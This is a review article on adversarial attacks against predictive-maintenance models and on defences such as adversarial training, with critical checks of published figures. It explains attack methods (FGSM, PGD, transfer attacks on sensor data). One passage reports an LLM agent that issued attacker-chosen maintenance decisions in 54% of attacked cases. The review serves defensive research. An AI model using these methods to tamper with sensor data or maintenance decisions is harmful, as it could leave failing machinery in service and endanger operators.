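# Defending predictive-maintenance models against adversarial inputs: methods, costs in accuracy and evidence under adaptive attack

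## How predictive-maintenance models work and how small changes to sensor data mislead them

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data about a machine's condition to schedule repairs before the machine fails. The older alternatives are to wait for a breakdown or to replace parts on a fixed schedule, whether or not they are worn. Sensors on an engine, pump or chemical reactor record measurements such as temperature, pressure, speed and vibration. A model, now usually a neural network, estimates the machine's health from these measurements, and a maintenance planner acts on the estimate.

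Anyone who can change the sensor recordings can therefore change the repair schedule. A false reading of "healthy" can leave a failing part in service, and a false alarm takes a sound machine out of service. Crude falsification would work but is easy to spot. However, neural networks also respond very strongly to certain tiny changes in their input. Researchers first studied this weakness in image recognition and began to study it in machinery around 2018.

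### The two tasks and the sliding window

Fault diagnosis is a classification task in which the model classifies a machine or process as being in its normal state or in one of several known fault states. Remaining useful life (RUL) is the time or number of operating cycles left before failure. Predicting it is a regression task because the output is a number.

The model reads a sliding window of the last k readings from each of d sensors. When a new reading arrives, the oldest drops out and the model predicts again. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant from 52 sensors over 32 time steps, or 1,664 numbers per input. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used windows of 30 cycles to predict the remaining useful life of jet engines. With a window of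 that length, one falsified reading stays in the model's input for 30 consecutive predictions.

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, across many labelled windows. A fault classifier returns one probability per state. Its usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the true state. An RUL model f returns a single number, and its usual loss is the squared error, (f(x) − y)², where x is the window and y the true remaining life. The remaining-life labels come from machines that ran to failure, because counting back from the failure gives the true value at every earlier moment. Researchers often cap these labels (at 125 cycles in *ConfGuard*) because an engine early in its life shows little wear that could distinguish 200 remaining cycles from 150. Most RUL papers report the root mean square error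 (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. An RMSE of 6 means that estimates are off by roughly six cycles.

### The test data

A few public datasets supply most of the evidence, and none of the main ones comes from a machine in service.

C-MAPSS is a NASA simulation of turbofan engines that wear until they fail. Each engine has 21 sensors, and each row describes one operating cycle. The most popular subset, FD001, covers 100 test engines with one operating condition and one fault type. Seven of its sensors never change, which leaves 14 useful ones. FD004 is harder, with six operating conditions and two fault types.

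The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, separator, stripper, compressor and mixer. *Twin Transformer using Gated Dynamic Learnable Attention mechanism for Fault Detection* (2024) describes the standard version as having 52 variables, most sampled every three minutes, and 21 faults. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used a much larger version with 28 fault types and 100 simulated runs of each.

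Bearings account for about 45% to 55% of failures in rotating machinery, according to figures cited in *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026). The common benchmark for diagnosing bearing faults comes from a test rig at Case Western Reserve University. Researchers put single faults, 7 to 40 thousandths of an inch across, into the balls, inner rings and outer rings of motor bearings and recorded the vibration at 12,000 or 48,000 samples a second.

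### How an attack works

An adversarial input is sensor data that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that the model's output is wrong. "Slightly" needs a number, and the usual one is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single reading:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i,

where x is the original window and x′ the altered one. The unit depends on how the researcher scaled the data. With each sensor scaled to unit variance, as in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark above, ε = 0.05 means one twentieth of a standard deviation. C-MAPSS studies tend to rescale every sensor to a common range, and there ε is a share of that range, so nobody should compare the two figures directly. Some attackers accept a different restriction altogether. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, for example, explores what altering a single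 variable can do, on the Tennessee Eastman data and on a set of steel-plate defects.

A linear model shows why small changes add up. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the 1,664 numbers in a window of 52 sensors and 32 time steps, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers each input with a negative weight by 0.05. No single reading looks odd, but each change raises the output by 0.0005, so together they raise it by 1,664 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.83. If the inputs were independent and had unit variance, the output would normally have a standard deviation of about 0.41, so the attack shifts it by about two standard deviations. If the sign of each change were random instead, the changes would mostly cancel and the output would typically move by only about 0.02. The effect of deliberate changes grows with the number of inputs,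 while the effect of random errors grows with its square root, so a model that tolerates sensor noise well can still be very vulnerable to attack.

A neural network is not linear, but close to any given input it behaves roughly as if it were, and its gradient plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses exactly this. It computes how the loss ℓ would change with each reading and moves every reading by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

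x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

Pozdnyakov and colleagues compared the effects of random noise and an adversarial attack on a real network. Their largest model diagnosed 89% of clean windows correctly. Randomly shifting each reading up or down by 0.03 standard deviations reduced its accuracy to 88%, while an FGSM shift of the same size reduced it to 54%. The gap narrows at large budgets, where random noise also does serious damage. At ε = 0.3, the same model scored 50% under noise and 46% under FGSM.

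One big step can overshoot or head the wrong way, because the gradient describes only the neighbourhood of the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₙ), y)) ).

Clipping moves any reading that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker repeats it from several starting points and keeps the most damaging result. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the same procedure started from the original input. DeepFool treats the boundary to the nearest wrong diagnosis as flat and steps towards it until the diagnosis changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

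For RUL the formulas stand and the loss changes, with some odd consequences. The gradient of the squared error is 2(f(x) − y) · ∇ₓf(x), so the FGSM step becomes

x′ = x + ε · sign(f(x) − y) · sign(∇ₓf(x)).

The factor sign(f(x) − y) shows only whether the model's prediction is already too high or too low. An attack that maximises the loss therefore raises overestimates and lowers underestimates, so the attacker cannot choose the direction for a given engine. In practice, the attacker also does not know the true remaining life, y. Replacing y with the model's own prediction makes both f(x) − y and the gradient zero, so a single FGSM step leaves the input unchanged, though PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random point. An attacker with a specific goal would instead ignore y and move the input along sign(∇ₓf(x)) to raise the prediction and postpone a repair, or in the opposite direction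 to trigger one.

An attack on a classifier either changes the diagnosis or fails, but an attack on an RUL model can shift the prediction by two cycles or a hundred. The cost of the error also depends heavily on its direction. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that a missed failure, which can follow from overestimating RUL, costs $50,000, and that an unnecessary preventive repair, which can follow from underestimating it, costs $200. That imbalance is plausible, but RMSE weights overestimates and underestimates equally.

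### What the attacker knows

These formulas use the gradient of the model under attack. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of that model, including its weights. A black-box attack does not, but definitions vary. Some allow the attacker to send a limited number of queries and see the answers, while others allow the attacker only to intercept data similar to the training set. Attackers who lack the model's gradients usually use a transfer attack. They train a substitute model on whatever data they have, compute adversarial inputs against it, and feed those inputs to the real model. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and targets the whole defended system.

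Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. It differs from generative adversarial networks and domain-adversarial learning. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces synthetic data and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities Using PR-GAN* (2026) uses this method to produce bearing signals. Domain-adversarial learning, covered in *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025), trains a model to ignore differences between operating conditions.

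### The first demonstrations

In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) describe their work as the first on deep-learning systems of this kind. That is probably true for RUL, but Specht and colleagues had published adversarial examples for condition-monitoring networks in 2018. Mode and Hoque trained three networks on FD001. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the series. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU, were recurrent networks, which read the series step by step and retain information from earlier steps. They attacked all three with FGSM and with 100 steps of BIM, at ε = 0.3 on normalised readings, and assumed the attacker had attached a device to the aircraft's internal data bus.

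The RMSE roughly doubled under FGSM and quadrupled under BIM. Mode and Hoque write that FGSM "increases" the CNN's error by 231%, but the error rose from 7.92 cycles to 18.35, which is 2.3 times as large, an increase of about 130%. For one engine, the CNN's estimate rose from 125 cycles to 176 under FGSM and 250 under BIM, which would postpone a repair. For another, it fell from 132 cycles to 97 under FGSM and 78 under BIM. For a third, the GRU's estimate stayed almost level, as a planner would expect for a healthy engine, for the first 104 cycles under FGSM and the first 129 under BIM before it began to fall.

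Adversarial inputs computed on one model also misled the others. BIM inputs computed on the CNN raised the GRU's RMSE from 5.77 to 24.12, nearly as much as a direct attack. On the LSTM, inputs computed on the CNN gave an RMSE of 28.45, more than the 26.35 from attacking the LSTM directly. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should never do worse than one without it, so the direct attack had not found the worst case, and the paper's errors are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could cause.

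Kundu, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *RobustPdM*, a follow-up from the same group that also proposes a defence, bear this out. They added PGD, PGD with 30 restarts and a fourth network, a bidirectional LSTM. The RMSEs at ε = 0.3, in cycles, were:

| Model | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 18.35 | 31.23 | 40.94 | 45.38 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 13.65 | 26.35 | 37.07 | 42.38 |
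| GRU | 5.77 | 11.22 | 25.79 | 36.14 | 40.56 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 5.81 | 12.77 | 26.23 | 36.97 | 41.03 |

Kundu and colleagues report RUL errors up to 11 times larger in their abstract, but the largest ratio in the table is about 7.3, for the LSTM. The ratio depends on the budget. At ε = 1.3, the GRU's RMSE rises to 82.89, more than 14 times its clean value, so an elevenfold error must come from a budget well above 0.3. A change of 1.3 on a normalised scale is not small. Even 0.3, which they call stealthy, is large, at more than a third of the 0 to 0.8 range in their plots of a normalised sensor.

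The direction of the result is secure, but there are further reasons to doubt the exact multiples. Both papers test only the 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data, on which the models do unusually well (the GRU's clean RMSE is 5.77 there, against 7.62 before that selection), and a smaller starting error makes every multiple larger. The gap between BIM and PGD is also bigger than expected, since the paper describes PGD as a minor improvement on BIM. Its pseudocode for the version with restarts has no gradient step inside the loop, which may be a slip in the write-up but makes the procedure hard to reconstruct.

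In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021) attacked bearing-fault classifiers without access to the models themselves. He cut the Case Western recordings into windows of a tenth of a second and reduced each to 12 summary features, such as the peak, the kurtosis and the dominant frequency. He assumed the attacker knew the features and had similar data, but did not know which algorithm the plant used. He trained a small neural network as a substitute, computed FGSM inputs on it, and passed them to seven conventional classifiers that had each scored an F1 of at least 0.95 on clean data. F1 combines missed faults and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier.

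At ε = 0.05, quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, fell from 0.96 to 0.52. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 1 to 0.83, a single decision tree to 0.91 and a small neural network to 0.95. The k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a sample according to the most similar training samples, stayed at 0.99. A transfer attack finds only the weaknesses that a model shares with the substitute, so k-nearest neighbours may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

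The results by class are more informative than the averages. At ε = 0.03, the random forest recognised only 160 of 658 healthy samples and labelled the other 498 as ball faults. It hardly ever labelled a faulty bearing healthy. The main harm was therefore many false alarms, which are expensive for the operator and eventually a reason to switch the system off, but pose a different danger from missed failures.

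Habibollahi Najaf Abadi changed the features, though, not the vibration signal. All 12 features come from one waveform, and some are tied together by definition. The crest factor, for example, is the peak divided by the root mean square. Shifting each feature separately by 0.03 may therefore give a combination of values that no bearing's vibration could produce. That is a problem for an attacker who can only tamper with the accelerometer, but not for one who can write to the feature table.

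### What later work confirmed

All three were early results from small experiments, each on one dataset. The best confirmation is a 2024 benchmark by Pozdnyakov and colleagues, a separate group working on a different machine and task. They attacked three unprotected networks: a plain multilayer network, a GRU and a temporal convolutional network (a CNN for sequences). FGSM at ε = 0.03, or three hundredths of a standard deviation, reduced accuracy from between 0.89 and 0.91 on clean data to between 0.49 and 0.54. This is far better evidence that very small changes can mislead these models than any C-MAPSS result at ε = 0.3.

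Pozdnyakov and colleagues also confirmed that transfer attacks are dangerous. They trained a substitute using only the real model's inputs and outputs, then used it to craft FGSM attacks. At the same budget, these attacks left accuracies between 0.52 and 0.54, almost the same as in the white-box tests. The researchers consider this the easiest attack to carry out and potentially the most dangerous. Their results are further evidence against relying on a single attack, since at ε = 0.3 the multilayer network kept 46% accuracy under PGD but only 24% under DeepFool.

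There is less confirmation for RUL. A University of Missouri master's thesis, *Adversarial robustness of deep learning enabled industry 4.0 prognostics*, found the same weakness in more model types and on a battery dataset, but it comes from the university where Mode, Hoque and Kundu worked. More independent support comes from Arunkumar and colleagues, who used a universal perturbation, a method they credit to Basak and colleagues. The attacker computes one fixed pattern of changes in advance and adds it to every window. In their experiments, a language-model agent read the RUL estimate and issued the maintenance decision. Protected only by a defensive prompt, it issued the decision the attacker wanted in 54% of attacked cases.

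## The case for training on attacked data

The attacks described so far work because a small change in the readings causes a large change in the output. Supporters of adversarial training regard this sensitivity as a defect in the model that training should repair. Ordinary training uses only genuine windows, so its loss does not penalise a network whose diagnosis flips when every reading moves by 0.03. Adding windows altered in this way, with their correct labels, trains the network to give the right diagnosis despite the change.

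Training on attacked data leaves the finished model as small and fast as before, and the plant needs no extra component to run it. It also makes no difference whether the attacker tampered with a sensor, a cable or a database, because the model receives the same altered numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) argues that a diagnosis system able to withstand deliberate attacks will also cope much better with random disturbances, which would be a benefit even if no attacker ever appears. *DODEM* (2023) proposes its own defence but still counts adversarial retraining among the most effective methods.

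### The objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training windows. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the attacker's changes to the window. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. The attacker chooses δ with full knowledge of the fixed weights, so the formula describes a white-box attack.

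For a linear model the inner problem has an exact solution. If f(x) = w·x and the loss is the squared error, the worst loss is

(|w·x − y| + ε Σ|wᵢ|)².

The attacker adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights to the model's existing error. For the linear model in the previous section, with 1,664 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this adds 0.83, as before. Training on this objective reduces the sum of absolute weights, for instance by making the model rely on fewer readings. A model that used only one reading, with a weight of 0.41, would have the same normal spread in its output, but the attacker could shift it by only 0.02. However, it would also discard the information in the other 1,663 readings, which is one reason robustness can reduce accuracy on clean data.

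A neural network has no such formula, so the trainer searches for a damaging δ with an attack such as FGSM or PGD. Most researchers also keep the ordinary loss, so that the model continues to fit genuine data:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · ℓ(f(x′), y),

where x′ is the attacked window. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and a very large λ makes the clean windows irrelevant.

### One training step

The trainer draws a batch of windows with their true labels. Holding the weights fixed, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the readings and uses it to build an attacked copy of each window. The copy keeps the original label because the machine's condition has not changed. The trainer then computes L on both versions, takes its gradient with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower L. Because this changes the network, the trainer has to compute new attacks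 for the next batch.

Danskin's theorem justifies treating x′ as fixed during the weight update. Under mild conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient evaluated at the worst-case input. This justification depends on the attack finding the worst-case input or one near it. If the attack is weak, training minimises a different loss that is easier to reduce.

Suppose an RUL model predicts 52 cycles for an engine with 50 left, and an attack moves the prediction to 70. The attack raises the squared error from 4 to 400. With λ = 1, the attacked copy accounts for 99% of the loss on that window, even though the clean and attacked errors have equal weight. An RUL model trained on squared error may therefore need a smaller λ than a classifier.

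Training on attacked data also takes more computation. A normal training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Generating an attacked copy with ten PGD steps adds ten of each, and using that copy in the weight update adds one more of each, so training takes roughly twelve times as long. This is practical for the small networks common in this field.

### The choices that matter

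FGSM examples take much less compute to generate than PGD examples, but training on them can lead to a form of gradient masking. The network can reach a low training loss by distorting its gradient near each training window, so that FGSM's single large step produces a harmless input while other inputs within the perturbation budget remain just as damaging. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so this distortion is less likely to defeat it.

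The trainer also has to choose a budget, ε. If ε is too small, the model isn't trained against stronger attacks, and if it is too large, no model can predict accurately. When two windows differ by no more than 2ε in any reading, an attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, and the model must make the same prediction for both. If one came from an engine with 10 cycles left and the other from an engine with 120, that prediction will be off by at least 55 cycles for one of them, however the model was trained. Some researchers train on a range of budgets because they don't know which one an attacker will use.

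The share of attacked windows in the training data has much the same effect as λ. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi perturbed 20% of his bearing training data with FGSM, which raised the lowest F1 on attacked samples among his classifiers to 0.9. Some of the classifiers, such as the random forest, have no usable gradient, so training on examples from a substitute network was the natural option.

The most consequential choice is whether to compute the adversarial examples once in advance or again at each training step. Precomputed examples exploit the weaknesses of the original, undefended network. The new network learns to correct those distortions, but this training doesn't search for the weaknesses it acquires in the process. Only examples recomputed at each step follow the min-max objective, in which the attacker responds to the current weights. Precomputed examples are still common in this field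 because they take little compute and are easy to add to an existing dataset.

### RobustPdM's approximate adversarial training

Kundu and colleagues make the largest claims for adversarial training in RUL prediction. They defended the same four networks they had attacked on FD001, comparing ordinary adversarial training with their own variant, approximate adversarial training. They report that the variant makes models up to 54 times more robust and is 11 times better than the ordinary method.

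The procedure first runs every attack on the trained network and collects the attacked windows with their correct labels. The network then trains on these windows in batches, with two modifications. In each epoch, Kundu and colleagues average the loss gradient over all the adversarial batches. They also divide the weights into m groups and replace each weight w with a quadratic approximation, q₀ + q₁w + q₂w². The idea of approximating the weights comes from hardware research, in which an approximate multiplier introduces small errors into a network's arithmetic that disturb the attack.

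Their argument for the approximation is that an attacker may not know about it. That could help against an attacker with an old copy of the model, but a white-box attacker knows the final weights, including the approximation. The averaging is less novel than it sounds, because ordinary training already averages the gradient within each batch. The pseudocode takes the gradient with respect to the readings where one would expect the weights, adds the update where one would expect subtraction, and does not specify what the quadratic is fitted to. These may be slips of notation, but they would make the method hard to reproduce.

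Kundu and colleagues trained models at attack budgets (ε) from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested them all at ε = 0.3. The RMSEs below, in cycles, are for the models trained at 0.3. The defended errors under attack are the original clean error plus the reported rise in error.

| Model | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Clean, ordinary training | Attacked, ordinary training | Clean, approximate training | Attacked, approximate training |
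|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 45.38 | 8.20 | 8.68 | 8.08 | 8.51 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 42.38 | 6.08 | 7.01 | 6.03 | 6.91 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 40.56 | 5.97 | 7.03 | 5.90 | 6.91 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 5.81 | 41.03 | 6.06 | 7.00 | 5.95 | 6.84 |

The attack in the table is PGD with restarts, the strongest of the four. On these figures, the defence raises clean error only slightly, by 3.5% to 4.3% with ordinary adversarial training and by 2.0% to 3.4% with the approximate version. Error under attack falls from more than 40 cycles to between 7 and 9, and the approximate version's is lower than the ordinary version's by less than a fifth of a cycle.

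### Where "54 times" comes from

The robustness ratio compares two increases in error:

(attacked error without the defence − clean error) ÷ (attacked error with the defence − clean error).

Suppose the clean error is 6 cycles, the attacked error is 60, and the defended model's error under attack is 7. The attack adds 54 cycles without the defence and 1 cycle with it, so the ratio is 54. A second defence that reduces the error to 6.5 has a ratio of 108, twice as large, although the half-cycle improvement is too small for a maintenance planner to notice. A third that leaves the error at 9 has a ratio of only 18, although it also removes most of the added error. When the error added under the defence is close to zero, small differences in it change the ratio greatly.

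The reported factor of 54 is the ratio of two increases in error. For the CNN under BIM, Kundu and colleagues report that the attack increased error by 20.12 cycles without the defence and by 0.37 with it. The total error under attack fell from 31.23 cycles, the figure in their attack results, to 8.29, a factor of about 3.8.

The reported elevenfold advantage over ordinary adversarial training seems to be a difference presented as a ratio. For the same network and attack, ordinary adversarial training scores 43 and the alternative scores 54, a difference of 11 but a ratio of about 1.26. The RMSEs being compared are 8.46 and 8.29 cycles.

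The numerator in each ratio is the increase without any defence. It is a property of the undefended CNN and should be the same in both comparisons, but Kundu and colleagues give it as 23.31 for ordinary training and 20.12 for the approximate version. Using 23.31 in both would raise the headline ratio from 54 to 63, with no change to the defence.

They make a similar mix-up in describing their results at ε = 1.3. The approximately trained GRU had an RMSE of 5.65 under FGSM, 6.29 under BIM, 7.70 under PGD and 8.05 under PGD with restarts. Ordinary adversarial training gave 7.67, 8.19, 8.95 and 9.21 under the same attacks, so the approximate version was better by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. They describe its errors as 5.8 to 10.3 times lower than those of ordinary adversarial training, but those multiples compare the defended GRU with the undefended one.

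### Which model did the test attacks target?

One of those GRU results is very odd because the RMSE is lower under FGSM at ε = 1.3 (5.65 cycles) than on clean data (5.90 cycles). The attack improved the predictions, so it plainly did not expose the model's weaknesses.

A budget of 1.3 also exceeds the normalised sensor range of 0 to 0.8 mentioned earlier. If the other sensors have similar ranges, an attacker with that budget can make a worn engine's window identical to a new engine's. By the midpoint argument, every model must then be wrong by tens of cycles on some engines. Even at ε = 0.3, the attacker can make two windows identical whenever no reading differs by more than 0.6, three quarters of the plotted range. The low errors in the table are therefore very unlikely to be worst cases.

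The simplest explanation is that the test attacks targeted the original networks. Kundu and colleagues do not state which model they used to compute these attacks, but they write that the defence trains on "previously crafted" examples, which their algorithm generates before the defended model exists. If the test attacks came from the same process, the defended model faced the kind of distortion it had trained on. Errors were lowest when the training and test budgets matched, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sound evaluation. For example, after ordinary adversarial training, FGSM raised the CNN's error by 0.40 cycles when the training budget matched the test budget of 0.3, compared with 0.90 for training at 0.1 and 0.83 at 0.7.

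A second, worse possibility is that the defended models were trained on data from the test engines, with the correct answers attached. Kundu and colleagues describe crafting adversarial examples from test data and then training the defended model on previously crafted examples, but their description doesn't make clear whether these are the same examples.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than its headline, namely that a network can learn to undo the distortions that a fixed attack on its predecessor produces, with little loss of clean accuracy on FD001. This is useful against an attacker who prepared the attack on an older copy of the model.

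### Power forecasts and hard disks

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) tested adversarial training outside aviation and, unusually for this field, on records from equipment in service. They first trained an LSTM on four years of a household's electricity use to predict the next day's consumption. They then predicted the remaining life of one Seagate hard disk model, using sensor data that the company Backblaze publishes from its own disks.

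The first defence from Krishan and colleagues, data augmentation, adds attacked copies of the training data at five budgets, each with its correct label. According to their pseudocode, the copies come from an attack on the best undefended model, so the method is again adversarial training with examples computed in advance. On the electricity data, scaled from 0 to 1, BIM at ε = 0.25 raised the undefended model's RMSE from about 0.076 to 0.458. Augmentation reduced this to 0.107. Clean error barely changed, at 0.076 after training on FGSM examples and 0.080 with BIM examples.

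The second defence, layer-wise hardening, changes only the weight updates, so the model never trains on an attacked window of sensor data. Each training iteration has an ordinary round followed by a second round in which the trainer adds ε · sign(g) to each layer's gradient g, with ε either fixed or chosen at random from a set range. The formula resembles FGSM, but it perturbs the gradients of the weights instead of the inputs. For the disks, the fixed value of ε was 7. The same study clips gradients at 0.5 in some runs to keep them stable, so adding 7 leaves little of the original gradient except its sign.

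The disk readings run from 0 to 255, and the attack budgets of 3 to 11 therefore amount to about 1% to 4% of the scale. The undefended model's clean RMSE was 0.0715. Under attack, the RMSEs were:

| Attack and budget | Undefended | Augmentation | Hardening, fixed ε | Hardening, random ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 3 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.142 |
| FGSM, ε = 7 | 0.215 | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.140 |
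| FGSM, ε = 11 | 0.298 | 0.048 | 0.116 | 0.140 |
| BIM, ε = 3 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.040 |
| BIM, ε = 7 | 0.251 | 0.013 | 0.197 | 0.057 |
| BIM, ε = 11 | 0.361 | 0.013 | 0.269 | 0.082 |

Augmentation performs best in every case. Hardening gives inconsistent results, and against FGSM at the smallest budget, both versions of it do slightly worse than no defence. Krishan and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the average budget of 7 used in training and the budget of 3 used in the test.

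Augmentation also lowered the clean error, from 0.0715 to 0.0206 with FGSM examples and 0.0129 with BIM examples. The augmented dataset is six times as large as the original, however, so the improvement may simply come from more training. A fair comparison would train the undefended model on six copies of the data with random noise added.

The constant 0.013 under BIM raises a further doubt. The model's dataset covers only the last five days of disks that failed, so the remaining life counts down in the same way for every disk. If the windows line up with that countdown, a model could score almost perfectly while ignoring the sensors, and changes to the sensor readings would not affect it. Krishan and colleagues do not test for this. The attacks were also mild in practical terms, since the worst undefended RMSE was less than nine hours if the errors are in days, as the plots suggest.

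As with RobustPdM, the attacked data used to test the augmented model appears to have been generated using the undefended model. Krishan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on "anticipating the types of perturbations" an attacker will use. They leave black-box attacks, and the budget at which the defence fails, to future work.

### Robustness to ordinary noise

Many engineers who use adversarial training in fault diagnosis are worried about noise rather than attackers. Bearings run next to gears, pumps and other motors, so a classifier trained on clean laboratory recordings can fail badly on a factory floor. Adding random noise to the training data helps. Adversarial training goes further by training the model on the small changes that most increase its error.

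*Adversarial training of multi-scale channel attention network for enhanced robustness* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports strong results from adding noise to the training data and adapting it as training proceeds. The method adds no computation when the model is in use. The paper's network diagnosed 99.44% of the Case Western bearing samples correctly at a signal-to-noise ratio of −3 dB, where the noise has about twice the power of the signal. On a second bearing dataset, from Paderborn University, adversarial training improved the accuracy of various models by an average of 36.42% at 0 dB, where the signal and the noise have equal power.

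This supports the argument in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* that defending against attacks also protects against random disturbances. The argument holds within the budget, because if no change of up to ε per reading can mislead the model, random changes of that size cannot either. Large random noise exceeds ε on many readings, so only experiments can show whether the defence helps there.

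Robustness to noise does not imply robustness to attack, as the linear example in the previous section showed. An accuracy of 99.44% in strong noise is a good reason to use adversarial training in a noisy factory, but it is very weak evidence that the model would withstand an attacker.

### Federated and staged training

A company rarely has enough examples of each fault to train a good classifier, and competitors do not want to share their data. In federated learning, each participant computes model updates on its own data and sends only those updates to a central server, which combines them. *Robust and Efficient Federated Learning for Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds adversarial training to this process. Each participant applies FGSM to a set share of its samples, computes the gradient of the loss, and uploads that gradient in encrypted form. The server averages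 the gradients, and every participant updates its copy of the model with the result.

In one experiment, five participants each held Case Western data for only one type of fault. Accuracy fell from 99.27% to 98.93% when the share of attacked samples rose from 20% to 60%, and from 99.27% to 98.87% when ε rose from 0.05 to 0.2. Resistance to noise improved in both cases. The losses are small, but most methods score close to 99% on this benchmark, so it is unlikely to reveal a larger loss.

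Wu and colleagues tested the model only against Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.2, so the experiment did not measure its resistance to FGSM or any other attack. They present gradient-based adversarial training as new to fault diagnosis, although Habibollahi Najaf Abadi had used FGSM samples to train bearing classifiers five years earlier. They assume the server and all participants are honest. A participant who uploaded false gradients could damage the shared model directly, and adversarial training on sensor data would not prevent this.

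Other recent work changes the order in which attacks are introduced during training. *Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise 24 faults, each a single failed transistor, from measurements at one point in a simulated network of four inverters, which convert direct current from sources such as solar panels into alternating current. Training proceeds in stages of increasing difficulty and includes PGD attacks at ε = 0.1. Later stages also reuse stored examples of earlier attacks, because a model trained only on the newest attack can lose its resistance to previous ones.

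The loss is the usual sum of an ordinary term and λ times a second term, but the second term covers the hardest 20% of samples and λ rises with the difficulty of the attack. λ is 0.1 for a constant bias added to the measurements, 0.2 for added noise, 0.35 for substituted false data, and 0.5 for a replayed old recording. This broader definition of an attack is useful because an intruder with access to the data path can replay last month's healthy signal, a change far larger than any small ε permits.

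### Distillation and gradient regularisation

Two other methods also change the training and leave the structure of the deployed model as it was. Defensive distillation applies to classifiers, which convert a score zᵢ for each fault into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the faults. One network is trained at a high temperature, and a second network then learns to reproduce its probabilities at the same temperature. The second network is deployed with T set back to 1. The softened probabilities show which faults resemble one another, and learning from them is meant to give a smoother model.

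The return to T = 1 has a stronger effect. The scores are now large relative to the temperature, so most probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes on any window that the network classifies confidently. This leaves FGSM with little usable gradient. However, the boundaries between diagnoses have not necessarily moved, and an attacker can recover a useful direction by computing gradients from the scores zᵢ instead of the probabilities. To that extent, distillation masks the gradient without removing the adversarial inputs. An RUL model returns a single number instead of class probabilities, so the method does not apply to it directly.

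Gradient regularisation adds a penalty for sensitivity:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ(∂ℓ/∂xᵢ)².

Penalizing the gradient is closely related to FGSM training. For a small ε, the loss is nearly linear around x, and an attacker can raise it by at most about ε Σ|∂ℓ/∂xᵢ|. A gradient penalty therefore approximates the inner maximum without constructing any attacked windows. The approximation holds only close to the training data, so a network's loss can be flat at every training window and still change sharply a short distance away.

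For RUL models, the penalty also weakens as the model fits its training data better, because the gradient of the squared error is zero whenever the prediction is exactly right, however steeply the prediction changes around that point. Penalising ∇ₓf(x), the sensitivity of the prediction itself, avoids this problem.

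## The case for cleaning the input before the model reads it

Adversarial training changes the model so that it can cope with altered readings. Supporters of input cleaning prefer to remove the attacker's changes before the model receives the window. Machinery seems well suited to this because sensors on one machine measure the same few physical processes, so their readings depend on one another, and inertia and heat capacity limit how fast any of them can change. An attacker who moves 1,664 numbers in whichever directions most disturb a network will usually break these relationships. A cleaning step can use those relationships to reconstruct the true readings.

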